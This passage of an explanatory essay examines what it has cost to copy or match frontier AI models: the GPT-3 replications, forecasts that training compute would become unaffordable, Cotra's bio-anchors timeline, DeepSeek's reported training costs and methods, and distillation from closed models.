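| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 | CoreWeave | below |
| OPT-175B | 23 | Meta | roughly equal |
| BLOOM | 25 | French state | equal in size, weaker in English |

Companies with their own money were faster. The Israeli start-up AI21 Labs began selling access to a 178-billion-parameter model in August 2021, less than 15 months after GPT-3, and reported similar performance. Former OpenAI staff who had worked on GPT-3 founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company may have privately matched GPT-3 that year. But no known copy arrived within nine months of GPT-3's release.

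### What else copying required

Ben Cottier, who studied the spread of GPT-3-like models in 2022, concluded that the largest obstacle was access to computing, followed by expertise in machine learning and engineering. The two were hard to separate because a team that makes mistakes has to pay for more computing. Hardware failures forced Meta's engineers to restart OPT-175B's training by hand at least 35 times in two months and replace more than 100 machines. Leahy had run into the same problem on a small scale when he copied GPT-2, ending up with a poor model despite having more hardware than OpenAI.

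OpenAI's publications did save its imitators some of this work. EleutherAI based the settings of GPT-NeoX-20B on those in the GPT-3 paper. Cottier guessed that this shortened the project by two weeks, with a range from zero to six. He estimated that publishing every such setting would save 1% to 20% of the computing needed to copy a model like GPT-3. On Li's estimate, that saving is worth at most about $0.9 million, so keeping the settings secret could not by itself have kept a rich company out for long.

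Collecting training data also took time. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's training text, and EleutherAI spent part of 2020 assembling its own collection, the Pile, from 22 sources. Once the Pile was public, later teams could skip that step. Meta used parts of it for OPT-175B.

Sponsors mattered most to the groups with the least money. Google, CoreWeave and the French state each covered costs that the recipients could not afford. The budget of B dollars in the time-to-budget formula does not include such gifts. In 2019, a student with €800 got the use of a machine worth tens of thousands, but nobody gave students a machine big enough for GPT-3. Larger models had fewer possible donors and required longer negotiations.

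For about two years, anyone who wanted their own model comparable to GPT-3 faced the cost of training one. In May 2022, researchers could avoid that cost by downloading OPT-175B, and two months later the public could do the same with BLOOM, if a somewhat weaker model was good enough. Both were still expensive to run. At two bytes per parameter, 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes of memory, more than four of the largest A100 GPUs can hold together.

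The weights spread faster than the price of training fell. In September 2022 the start-up MosaicML, which sold training services, quoted less than $500,000 for a model of GPT-3's quality. It proposed a network about a sixth of the size, trained on more text, and its 30-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3's published scores in June 2023. Compared with Li's $4.6 million, the quote implies that the cost fell by a factor of at least 2.6 a year, close to Karpathy's rate for GPT-2. By then the cost no longer kept out a well-funded start-up, but half a million dollars was still ten times what OpenGPT-2 had cost, and far more than two students could afford.

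## Forecasts that progress would soon become unaffordable

Students and small companies could not afford to copy GPT-3, but a rich company could. Other forecasters asked when the largest training runs would become too expensive for anyone, including the US government. Most of them extended a past trend in computing, estimated what it would cost to continue, and compared that cost with the most anyone could spend.

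### A trend that would outgrow the economy

In May 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing used in the largest AI training runs had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling about every 3.4 months, or growing about 11-fold a year. Two months later, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), a guest post for the research group AI Impacts, estimated how long anyone could keep paying for this growth.

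The price of computing was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, far too slowly to offset the growth in the computing used by the largest training runs. Carey calculated that the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He started from AlphaGo Zero, whose total cost he put at about $10 million. That is well below the commonly quoted $35 million because he assumed that using its own chips cost Google about a tenth of what it charged customers.

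He then set two ceilings. A technology company might spend $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. The time left is

years = log10(ceiling / $10 million) × years per tenfold rise

This gives 3.7 to 4.6 years for a company and 4.9 to 6 years for the government. Carey added three or four years in case specialised hardware made computing 1,000 times cheaper, and concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years, so it would have to end between early 2022 and mid-2028. His formula inverts one of the rates, and correcting it brings the dates forward by up to ten months. A budget ten times larger would extend the trend by little more than a year.

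Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise for CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. They measured computing in petaFLOPS-days, the work of a machine that does 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Renting that much from Google cost about $450. The trendline called for a model of just over one million petaFLOPS-days by the end of 2021, and its price then rose quickly:

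| Date | Cost of the largest run on the trendline | Comparable expense |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | over $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | the search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | about $450 billion | a year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP |
| June 2026 | over $20 trillion | the entire US GDP |

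If the computing a dollar buys doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break "within two to three years at the latest". They thought chips might run out even sooner than money, because by December 2025 a single model on the trendline would occupy every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years. They also doubted that developers could coordinate so many chips. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, and passing results between thousands of chips caused congestion.

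Growth in training compute fell below the trend earlier than either forecast required. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaFLOPS-days in 2020, less than a fifth of the 20,000 on CSET's trendline. That was about twice the 1,860 that Carey gives for AlphaGo Zero two and a half years earlier, whereas the trend implied about 500-fold growth over that period. One million petaFLOPS-days is 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that only a few models were above 10^26 FLOP in 2025, more than three years after the trendline approached that level. CSET's follow-up report, *Scaling AI*, also found that the compute used for the largest models seemed to be growing more slowly than in the 2010s.

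OpenAI's Greg Brockman, however, had told a congressional committee in 2018 that the trend in training compute would continue for another five years on existing types of hardware, a prediction Carey called bold. Continuing CSET's trendline to mid-2023 gives about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. GPT-4, which came out that March and was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, used roughly a hundredth of that.

Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that growth at that rate would become too expensive to sustain. But the spending limits they calculated had little to do with when the trend ended. Growth slowed while the largest training runs still cost millions of dollars, and several companies could have paid a hundred times more. Both forecasts allowed for an earlier slowdown, since Carey described his dates as upper bounds and Lohn and Musser suspected that the slowdown had already begun.

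Lohn and Musser's advice to governments has held up less well. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on larger models, and recommended investing in talented researchers "rather than simply outspending rivals on computing power". Yet the computing used to train the largest models rose more than 300-fold in about five years, from GPT-3 to the first models above 10^26 FLOP. They also estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 83,000 GPUs for a year, at a cost of over $2 billion, and saw serious technical obstacles to using that many chips together. Leading developers have since learned to train on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at once.

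### The price of a 5% error rate

Carey, Lohn and Musser asked how long spending could grow. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, asked what that spending would buy. They collected 1,058 papers and compared the performance of the models with the computing each had used. Their best data came from ImageNet, where the error rate is the share of photographs that a model labels wrongly with its first guess. The best model in 2020 had an error rate of 11.5%. (The 93% accuracy that cost $1,000 in 2017 came from an easier test, which gives a model five guesses.)

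Some of the expense is inherent in the method. To make predictions k times better, a statistical model needs at least k² times as much data. Deep-learning models usually have more parameters than training examples, so the network has to grow along with the data. The cost of training depends on network size multiplied by data, which makes it rise by at least k² × k² = k⁴. In practice it rose much faster. Thompson and colleagues fitted a power law,

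compute = A × (1 / error)^α

and found an exponent α of 9, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 13.9. Halving the error therefore takes 2^9, or about 500, times as much compute.

They used the fit to price an error rate of 5%. The constant A cancels out when one error rate is compared with another:

extra compute = (11.5 / 5)^α = 2.3^α

For α = 9, this comes to about 1,800. Thompson and colleagues estimated that the 11.5% model had taken about 10^14 billion operations and $1 million, so a 5% model should take 1.8 × 10^17 billion operations and $1.8 billion. But they published much larger figures of 10^19 billion operations and $100 billion. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021), published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, repeated the $100 billion figure a few paragraphs after stating that costs rise with the ninth power.

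The two figures do not fit together. The larger one almost certainly comes from a second fit, which used the capacity of the chips that each model trained on instead of the operations it performed. That fit had an exponent of about 14, and 2.3^14 is 116,000, close to the factor of 100,000 that Thompson and colleagues reported. Every extra unit in the exponent multiplies the price by 2.3:

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Extra compute | Cost of 5% error |
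|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | theoretical minimum | 28 times | $28 million |
| 7 | low end of the confidence interval | 340 times | $340 million |
| 9 | best fit to operations | 1,800 times | $1.8 billion |
| 14 | fit to chip capacity | 116,000 times | $116 billion |

The data were consistent with any exponent between 7 and 14, so a 5% model could have cost anywhere from a few hundred million dollars, which a large company could afford, to more than $100 billion.

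In a 2022 revision of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson and colleagues estimated that reaching a 5% error rate would cost about $1 billion, a hundredth of their 2020 estimate. The revision covered more papers, and the best model now had an error rate of 9%. They estimated that reaching 5% would take 567 times more compute than that model had used. The exponent for chip capacity had fallen to 10.8. To the nearest power of ten, they gave the 9% model of 2022 the same compute and cost as the 11.5% model of 2020, although an exponent of 14 implies that the improvement should have taken about 30 times as much compute.

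Their other projections changed even more. For object detection, in which a program finds and outlines the objects in a picture, the 2020 paper estimated that reaching a 30% error rate would cost 10^15 dollars, several times the output of the world economy. The revision lowered that to $1 million. The exponent had dropped from about 50 to 16, and the new estimate was still based on only 20 models.

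Thompson and colleagues drew a trend on which the best ImageNet model would reach a 5% error rate by 2025. No model appears to have done so by then, but it is hard to attribute this to cost. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set, the images used to measure error, are wrong. A program that identified every photograph correctly would therefore have an error rate of about 6%, and could reach 5% only by reproducing some of the mistakes. Researchers also had less reason to try, because the largest projects had moved from images to games and then to language, as Lohn and Musser describe. Nobody is known to have spent even $1 billion on an image classifier. The claim that a 5% error rate would cost too much is therefore unsettled.

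Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay $100 billion either. They wrote in the magazine that it would be unreasonable to assume researchers would follow the curve all the way, since they would either find cheaper methods or give up. They used the number to show how much cheaper the methods had to become. They also gave examples of costs that were already changing decisions. OpenAI had left a known mistake in GPT-3 because retraining was too expensive, and a European supermarket chain had dropped a system that improved its sales predictions.

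In Thompson and colleagues' own data, three years of better algorithms were worth as much as a tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, a $100 billion model would cost $1 billion after six years, even without cheaper chips. Thompson and colleagues doubted that the gains applied fully to the best models. They also pointed out that designers had used past gains to build larger systems, so the total cost kept rising.

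Diminishing returns also occur outside image recognition. According to CSET, raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that worked from about 65% to 75%. Ten times the money cut the failure rate by a factor of 1.4, which means the budget grew as roughly the seventh power of the reduction in failures. Whether that is too expensive depends on what the improvement is worth, which an error rate does not measure. A system that fails less often may be able to do jobs that nobody would have trusted to the earlier one.

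### When anyone could afford transformative AI

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when transformative AI would become affordable. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she defined it as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

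Nobody knew how much computing it would take to train such a system. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used comparisons with nature to make several guesses. The main ones started from the computing power of a human brain and varied how long the tasks were that the system had to learn. The most extreme counted all the computation that animal brains had done over the course of evolution. She weighted the guesses and then asked when somebody would be able to pay for that much computing:

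affordable compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Cotra used the time-to-budget formula with a growing budget. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double about every two years until it reached 1% of GDP. Her median date for affordable transformative AI was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100. This is a cost argument, though a much more careful one than most, because it implies that the necessary computing would probably remain too expensive for everybody for about three decades.

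No one can check the date Cotra forecast yet, but the writer Scott Alexander compared her inputs with Epoch AI's measurements in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). Her estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, but she had greatly underestimated gains in algorithmic efficiency. She expected it to improve by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI's figure was 200%, which means it triples each year.

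Her estimate came mainly from one study of ImageNet, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, had halved every 16 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 68% a year, but Cotra assumed slower progress. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow test like ImageNet, whereas nobody could practise on a transformative system that did not exist. Alexander thinks she should have assumed faster progress instead, because matching AlexNet was an easy task for which people had already found most of the savings, while the most advanced systems still had plenty of room to improve. Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any other.

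The error matters because it compounds every year. By Alexander's account, Cotra's assumptions and those of a later version of her model implied that effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. Epoch AI's figures imply a factor of 10.7. Alexander puts the gap at twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 21.6 years to cross at the slower rate and 11.7 at the faster one. Raising only the algorithmic factor, from 1.3 to 3, shortens the wait to 13.1 years, so the algorithmic factor accounts for most of the difference.

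The later version, by Tom Davidson, added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model in 2025, he got 2030. The model still depends on a guess about how much computing is enough, and better measurements of growth don't improve that guess. Critics complained most often that the biological comparisons were arbitrary, but these turned out to matter less than the estimate for algorithms, which few critics paid attention to. The blogger nostalgebraist did, objecting that an elaborate model rested on a few rough estimates, including that one.

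In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, thought that training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. She still listed the need for massive investment among the reasons transformative AI might take longer.

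### Budgets grew too

Cotra's spending assumption looked extravagant to some people at the time. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her numbers with those from a 2022 forecasting tournament that included superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests. The superforecasters' median forecast was that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, and even the most aggressive version of their forecast was $70 million. They expected spending to double only every 8.4 years after that. Developing a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so Cotra's $1 billion was much closer.

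The money available to the largest companies has grown even more than the cost of individual models. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025 and were on course to spend $725 billion in 2026, a rise of 77%, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

In 2018 Carey thought that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment and that only a government could reach $200 billion. The $725 billion in capital spending for 2026 averages about $180 billion per company, close to his limit for a government. But his limits were for a single experiment, whereas most of the capital spending pays for buildings and equipment that last for years and have other uses, such as answering customers' queries and running other companies' software. Nobody is known to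 have trained a $200 billion model. Still, a forecast based on 2018 research budgets would have badly underestimated how much companies could raise once they expected AI to be profitable.

Carey's arithmetic still applies to the slower trend that followed. Alexander reports Epoch AI figures showing that the computing used for the largest runs grows by a factor of 3.6 a year. With the price declines that Carey assumed, costs would double or triple annually, and a run that costs $500 million in 2026 would reach $200 billion between 2032 and 2035. A ceiling ten times higher would be reached two to three years later, compared with about one year later on the old trend.

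## The $10 million remark and DeepSeek

Carey and Cotra asked what the richest companies and governments could afford. In June 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, visited New Delhi and took a question about what an Indian start-up could do with a much smaller budget, $10 million.

### The exchange in Delhi

Rajan Anandan, a former head of Google India, asked where a team with "three super-smart engineers, having not 100, but USD 10 million each" could build something substantial, according to Analytics Drift. The wording could mean $30 million in total, but Altman took it as $10 million. He replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Later reports often leave out his next sentence, which DailyAI quotes: "You shouldn't try, and it's your job to like trying anyway." Altman added that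 he believed both things.

Altman said at the same event that a nationally funded AI effort seemed like a good idea (Phartiyal, 2023, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research*), so he was not dismissing India as a whole. When Indian executives took offence, he protested on Twitter that the question had been about competing "with $10 million, which I really do think is not going to work", and that he had still told people to try. He also called it the wrong question, according to SightsIn Plus.

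Altman returned to Delhi on 5 February 2025, two weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best. According to Storyboard18, he explained that he had made the remark at "a very specific time" for scaling, and said he still thought it expensive "to stay on frontier of pre-trained models". A year later, at the India AI Impact Summit, he called India "well positioned to lead in AI". Business Today (2026) described this as a notable shift from 2023, but it is compatible with his earlier remark because a country of India's size can spend far more than $10 million.

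### DeepSeek's bill

DeepSeek released the weights of its model V3 in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which is V3 with further training to reason step by step before answering. R1 scored about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which was ahead on six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek listed both. Investors sold technology shares, and much of the attention went to the $5.576 million that DeepSeek gave as V3's training cost, little more than half of Anandan's $10 million.

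The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates this figure by multiplying the hours DeepSeek's chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia designed for China under US export rules. DeepSeek gave R1's additional cost only in September 2025, in the supplement to Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*.

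| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, a first reasoning model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: final training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

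Some headlines gave $294,000, the sum of the last three stages, as the cost of R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that this excluded about $6 million spent on the base model.

Many people suspected that DeepSeek had understated its costs, but the arithmetic supports the company. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so pre-training took about

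6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI calculates that the chips would need to run at only 23% of their theoretical speed to finish training in the reported hours, an unimpressive rate, and concludes that the figures are high if anything. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar result with standard formulas, which predicted 2.5 million GPU-hours. Neither check is proof, because outsiders can verify the size of the model but not the amount of text it was trained on.

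### What the figure leaves out

DeepSeek said in the V3 report that its total excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation removes one component to see how much it contributes.) Some of these experiments were large. DeepSeek trained models of two smaller sizes on about a trillion tokens each to test a kind of arithmetic that takes less computing power. The total would also exclude any abandoned attempts at V3, though the final run never had to return to an earlier state. The $294,000 for R1 also excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips.

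V3's post-training also distilled reasoning ability from an early model in the R1 series. The 5,000 GPU hours listed for that stage can hardly include training the early model, since R1-Zero later took 101,000 GPU hours to train.

The figure also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. It counts two months' use of a cluster at a rental rate, but DeepSeek owned the cluster it used. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, valued 50,000 chips of this generation at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each, in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. At that price, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would cost about $41 million.

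Other developers' spending offers a way to estimate what DeepSeek's whole project cost. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final training runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's spending on computing for research and development, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 9.6% of OpenAI's. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, its final runs, at $5.87 million, imply a total computing cost of $26 million to $61 million. This estimate is rough because the shares have wide error bars and nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much it experimented.

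DeepSeek as a whole had far more than $10 million in resources. Amodei cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that it had about 50,000 chips, which he valued at $1 billion. DeepSeek could use them for years and on many projects, so calling $1 billion the cost of V3 would be as misleading as calling $5.6 million the cost of DeepSeek's research. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes an interview in which DeepSeek's chief executive said "Money has never been the problem for us" and complained instead about the shortage of advanced chips.

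### How V3 used less compute

Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took 30.84 million GPU hours to train on H100s, 11 times as many as V3, and performed no better. Most of the difference in GPU hours probably comes from a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary network uses every parameter to process every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but most belong to small sub-networks called experts. In nearly every layer, a router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and one more expert processes every token. As a result, each token uses 37 billion parameters, an eleventh as many as in Llama.

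This design is hard to train. If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the others learn little and their chips sit idle. DeepSeek added a bonus to each expert's score, lowering it when the expert was overloaded and raising it when the expert was underused. The experts are also on different chips, which have to exchange data constantly. The cluster would otherwise have spent about as much time communicating as calculating, so DeepSeek scheduled the two to happen at once and sent each token to at most four of its eight-chip servers.

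Another saving came from low-precision arithmetic. Developers usually store the numbers in a network in 16 bits during training. DeepSeek used 8 bits for most of the heavy calculations, which in theory doubles their speed. Eight bits cover a narrow range, though, so one unusually large number can make all the others that share its scale less accurate. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, added up results at higher precision, and left sensitive parts of the network in their original format. In its tests on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

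V3's compressed attention mainly makes the model cheaper to run. A language model uses every earlier token to write the next one, and it normally stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token, called keys and values. In a long conversation these take up a lot of memory. V3 instead stores a single short summary for each token, from which it can recover both. This requires extra arithmetic when the text is long, according to Epoch AI. The memory savings helped in training R1, which required the model to write millions of long answers.

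R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning, which means trial and reward. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and simple rules checked whether the final result was right and in the requested format. Each answer then received a score relative to the others in its group:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training method that compared a model's answers with each other, then made those with positive scores more likely and the rest less likely. This simplified an older method and used fewer resources, according to the paper. The training took $202,000 of computing and raised the model's accuracy on a US mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%.

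A small team could not easily have discovered all of DeepSeek's techniques. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the most important ones work best at large scale.

The difference in training compute between R1 and o1 is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's estimates for R1 add up to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, of which reasoning training accounts for 6 × 10^23. The reasoning estimate rests on a guess about how many answers the model wrote, and it implied a cost of about $1 million, more than three times what DeepSeek later reported. An error in it would hardly change the total, because V3 accounts for most of the compute. OpenAI has never disclosed o1's training compute, so the comparison is speculative. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates with low precision took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, then o1 took about ten times as much compute as R1.

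### Was DeepSeek ahead of the trend?

Amodei accepted DeepSeek's number but denied that V3 was a breakthrough. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about 4 a year. He also judged V3 worse than the leading US models, by an amount equivalent to a factor of 2 in cost. Together, these factors implied that a model like V3 should cost an eighth as much to train as US models from a year earlier. He concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

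He had a stake in the answer, as the head of a rival company who was arguing for stricter export controls. But he supplied enough detail for a test. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and V3's training came 7 to 10 months after Sonnet's. If "a few" means two to five, Sonnet cost between 3.6 and 9 times as much as V3. The expected ratio, at a factor of 4 a year and with Amodei's allowance for quality, is

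2 × 4^(7/12) to 2 × 4^(10/12) ≈ 4.5 to 6.3

V3 was therefore roughly on the trend, and exactly on it if Sonnet cost $25 million to $35 million. Amodei's factor of 8 is a little too high because he assumed a full year between the two models.

The expected ratio depends heavily on the allowance for quality. Without it, the ratio is only 2.2 to 3.2, and V3 was cheaper than the trend predicts even if Sonnet cost just $20 million. DeepSeek considered V3 comparable to Sonnet on standard benchmarks, though slightly worse at engineering tasks, while Amodei found Sonnet much better at real-world coding. The trend is also uncertain. MIRI's lowest estimate, a factor of 16 a year in compute, would put the expected ratio at 5 to 10 with no allowance for quality.

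A comparison with GPT-4 covers a longer period. Altman said in 2023 that training OpenAI's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, was better, and cost at most an eighteenth as much, which implies that training costs fell by a factor of at least 5 a year. Altman may have been counting expenses that DeepSeek left out, so the rate could be lower. The result is still close enough to Amodei's factor of 4 that someone who knew the trend in 2023 could have expected a model like V3.

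### Two readings of the remark

Many people took Altman to mean that a team with $10 million could never build something like the ChatGPT of 2023. On that reading, his argument about the price of a training run failed 18 months after he made it. The time-to-budget formula gives 20 months for the cost to fall from $100 million to $10 million, at a factor of 4 a year. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, that is November 2024, when DeepSeek was training V3.

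A start-up with $10 million still could not have repeated DeepSeek's project, because the experiments would have cost several times its budget. If the same rate of price decline is applied to my estimate of $26 million to $61 million, the computing for such a project would have dropped to $10 million between about August 2025 and April 2026, excluding salaries. But by then nobody needed to repeat the project, because DeepSeek had published the weights. Anyone could download the capability for free, so the cost of repeating the project no longer limited who could have it.

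Altman's own words better fit a different reading, that $10 million is not enough to build a model at the frontier of the day. He spoke of competing "with us", and OpenAI was going to keep improving its models. Read this way, his claim has held up to December 2026. V3 came close to the frontier but did not reach it. Amodei compared it to US models 7 to 10 months older, and Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind in software efficiency.

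R1 comes close to being a counterexample because it matched o1 within months. Amodei attributed this to timing, since reasoning training was so new that every company was spending little on it, and raising the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. He expected this opportunity to end as companies increased that spending to hundreds of millions. R1 was also built on DeepSeek's V3 model, and the company had thousands of chips.

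Anandan asked for less than either reading assumes. He asked where a small team could build "something truly substantial", and a team that starts from someone else's weights can do a lot with $10 million. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama that developers adapted to South-East Asian languages using about 76,000 GPU-hours. At DeepSeek's figure of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $150,000.

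## Distillation: buying a capability from the model that has it

DeepSeek gave its weights away, but many companies with leading models keep theirs private. A rival can still distill such a model, because distillation requires only the model's outputs to train on, and the developer sells those to the public. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model therefore can't count on the expense to protect its lead, since a rival may not have to spend as much to match it.

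The price of an output mostly reflects what it costs to run the model, so each customer pays only a tiny share of what the model cost to develop. A follower's bill is roughly

cost = base model + (tokens bought × price per token) + fine-tuning

The base model is already pre-trained, and it is free if its weights are public. Fine-tuning is a short round of further training. Anthropic's Fable, an expensive model, costs $50 per million output tokens, according to Fortune (2026). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling DeepSeek's R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text. That much text from Fable would cost $200,000.

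### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the method its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). In their version, the student sees the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer. For a language model, that means a probability P for each token v that could come next, and the student trains to minimise

loss = −Σ P_teacher(v) × log P_student(v)

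Suppose the teacher gives "doctor" a probability of 60%, "nurse" 30% and "vet" 10%. From this one example, the student learns that all three words fit and how well each one fits. Hinton and his co-authors tested how much information such probabilities carry by removing every 3 from a student's training set of handwritten digits. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected one setting. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

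Customers of a closed model usually cannot see the full list of probabilities. They get text, in which each token is a single draw from that list, and their student minimises

loss = −log P_student(the token the teacher wrote)

The two losses are equal when averaged over many samples. Sampled text therefore gives the student the same information with more noise, so the student needs more of it. It would have to see the sentence many times to learn that "nurse" is half as likely as "doctor". However, text can be bought, and the teacher and student can divide it into different tokens. Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on sampled text, but the name is now established.

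### The imitators of 2023

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University released Alpaca, a distilled model that cost less than $600 to make. They started from the smallest version of LLaMA, a model that Meta had shared with researchers. They paid less than $500 to generate 52,000 instructions and answers with a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Fine-tuning LLaMA on this data took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. Five of the students involved compared answers from Alpaca and the OpenAI model without knowing which model had produced them. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

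An internal memo by a Google engineer, "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", leaked that May. He wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. His case rested partly on distillation, but also on LLaMA's leaked weights and a new method for fine-tuning models cheaply.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether such copies were as good as they looked. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted online. About 70 paid raters compared the fine-tuned models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and judged about 70% of the imitations to be as good or better.

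The imitators did much worse on benchmarks of knowledge and programming. Training on the broad collection of conversations did not raise accuracy on any benchmark and sometimes lowered it, and adding more conversations did not help. The imitators had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitator explained the same machine-learning method in almost the same format, but nearly everything in the imitator's explanation was wrong. Raters without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors.

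The design of the experiment explains much of this result. The base models were weak, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, and had learned far less from the web than ChatGPT. The imitation data was at most 150 million tokens, which Gudibande and colleagues describe as about a thousandth of what pre-training uses. It consisted mostly of ordinary chat, which teaches a model how to answer but supplies few of the facts that the benchmarks tested. The researchers also did not show raters any programming questions, which they considered too hard to judge reliably.

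Narrow imitation worked far better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of one benchmark, and a model trained on them came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that benchmark. The researchers concluded that open developers should work on better base models, since matching ChatGPT broadly would take either a stronger base model or an enormous amount of imitation data.

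### What reasoning models changed

By January 2025, better base models were free to download, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. DeepSeek fine-tuned several of these on about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had written. Unlike the chat data of 2023, the examples contained R1's working as well as its answers, so the fine-tuned models could learn the steps that led to a result. In mathematics, DeepSeek could also check the results and discard wrong solutions.

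Epoch AI lists the scores on three tests. AIME is a US mathematics competition, MATH contains somewhat easier competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
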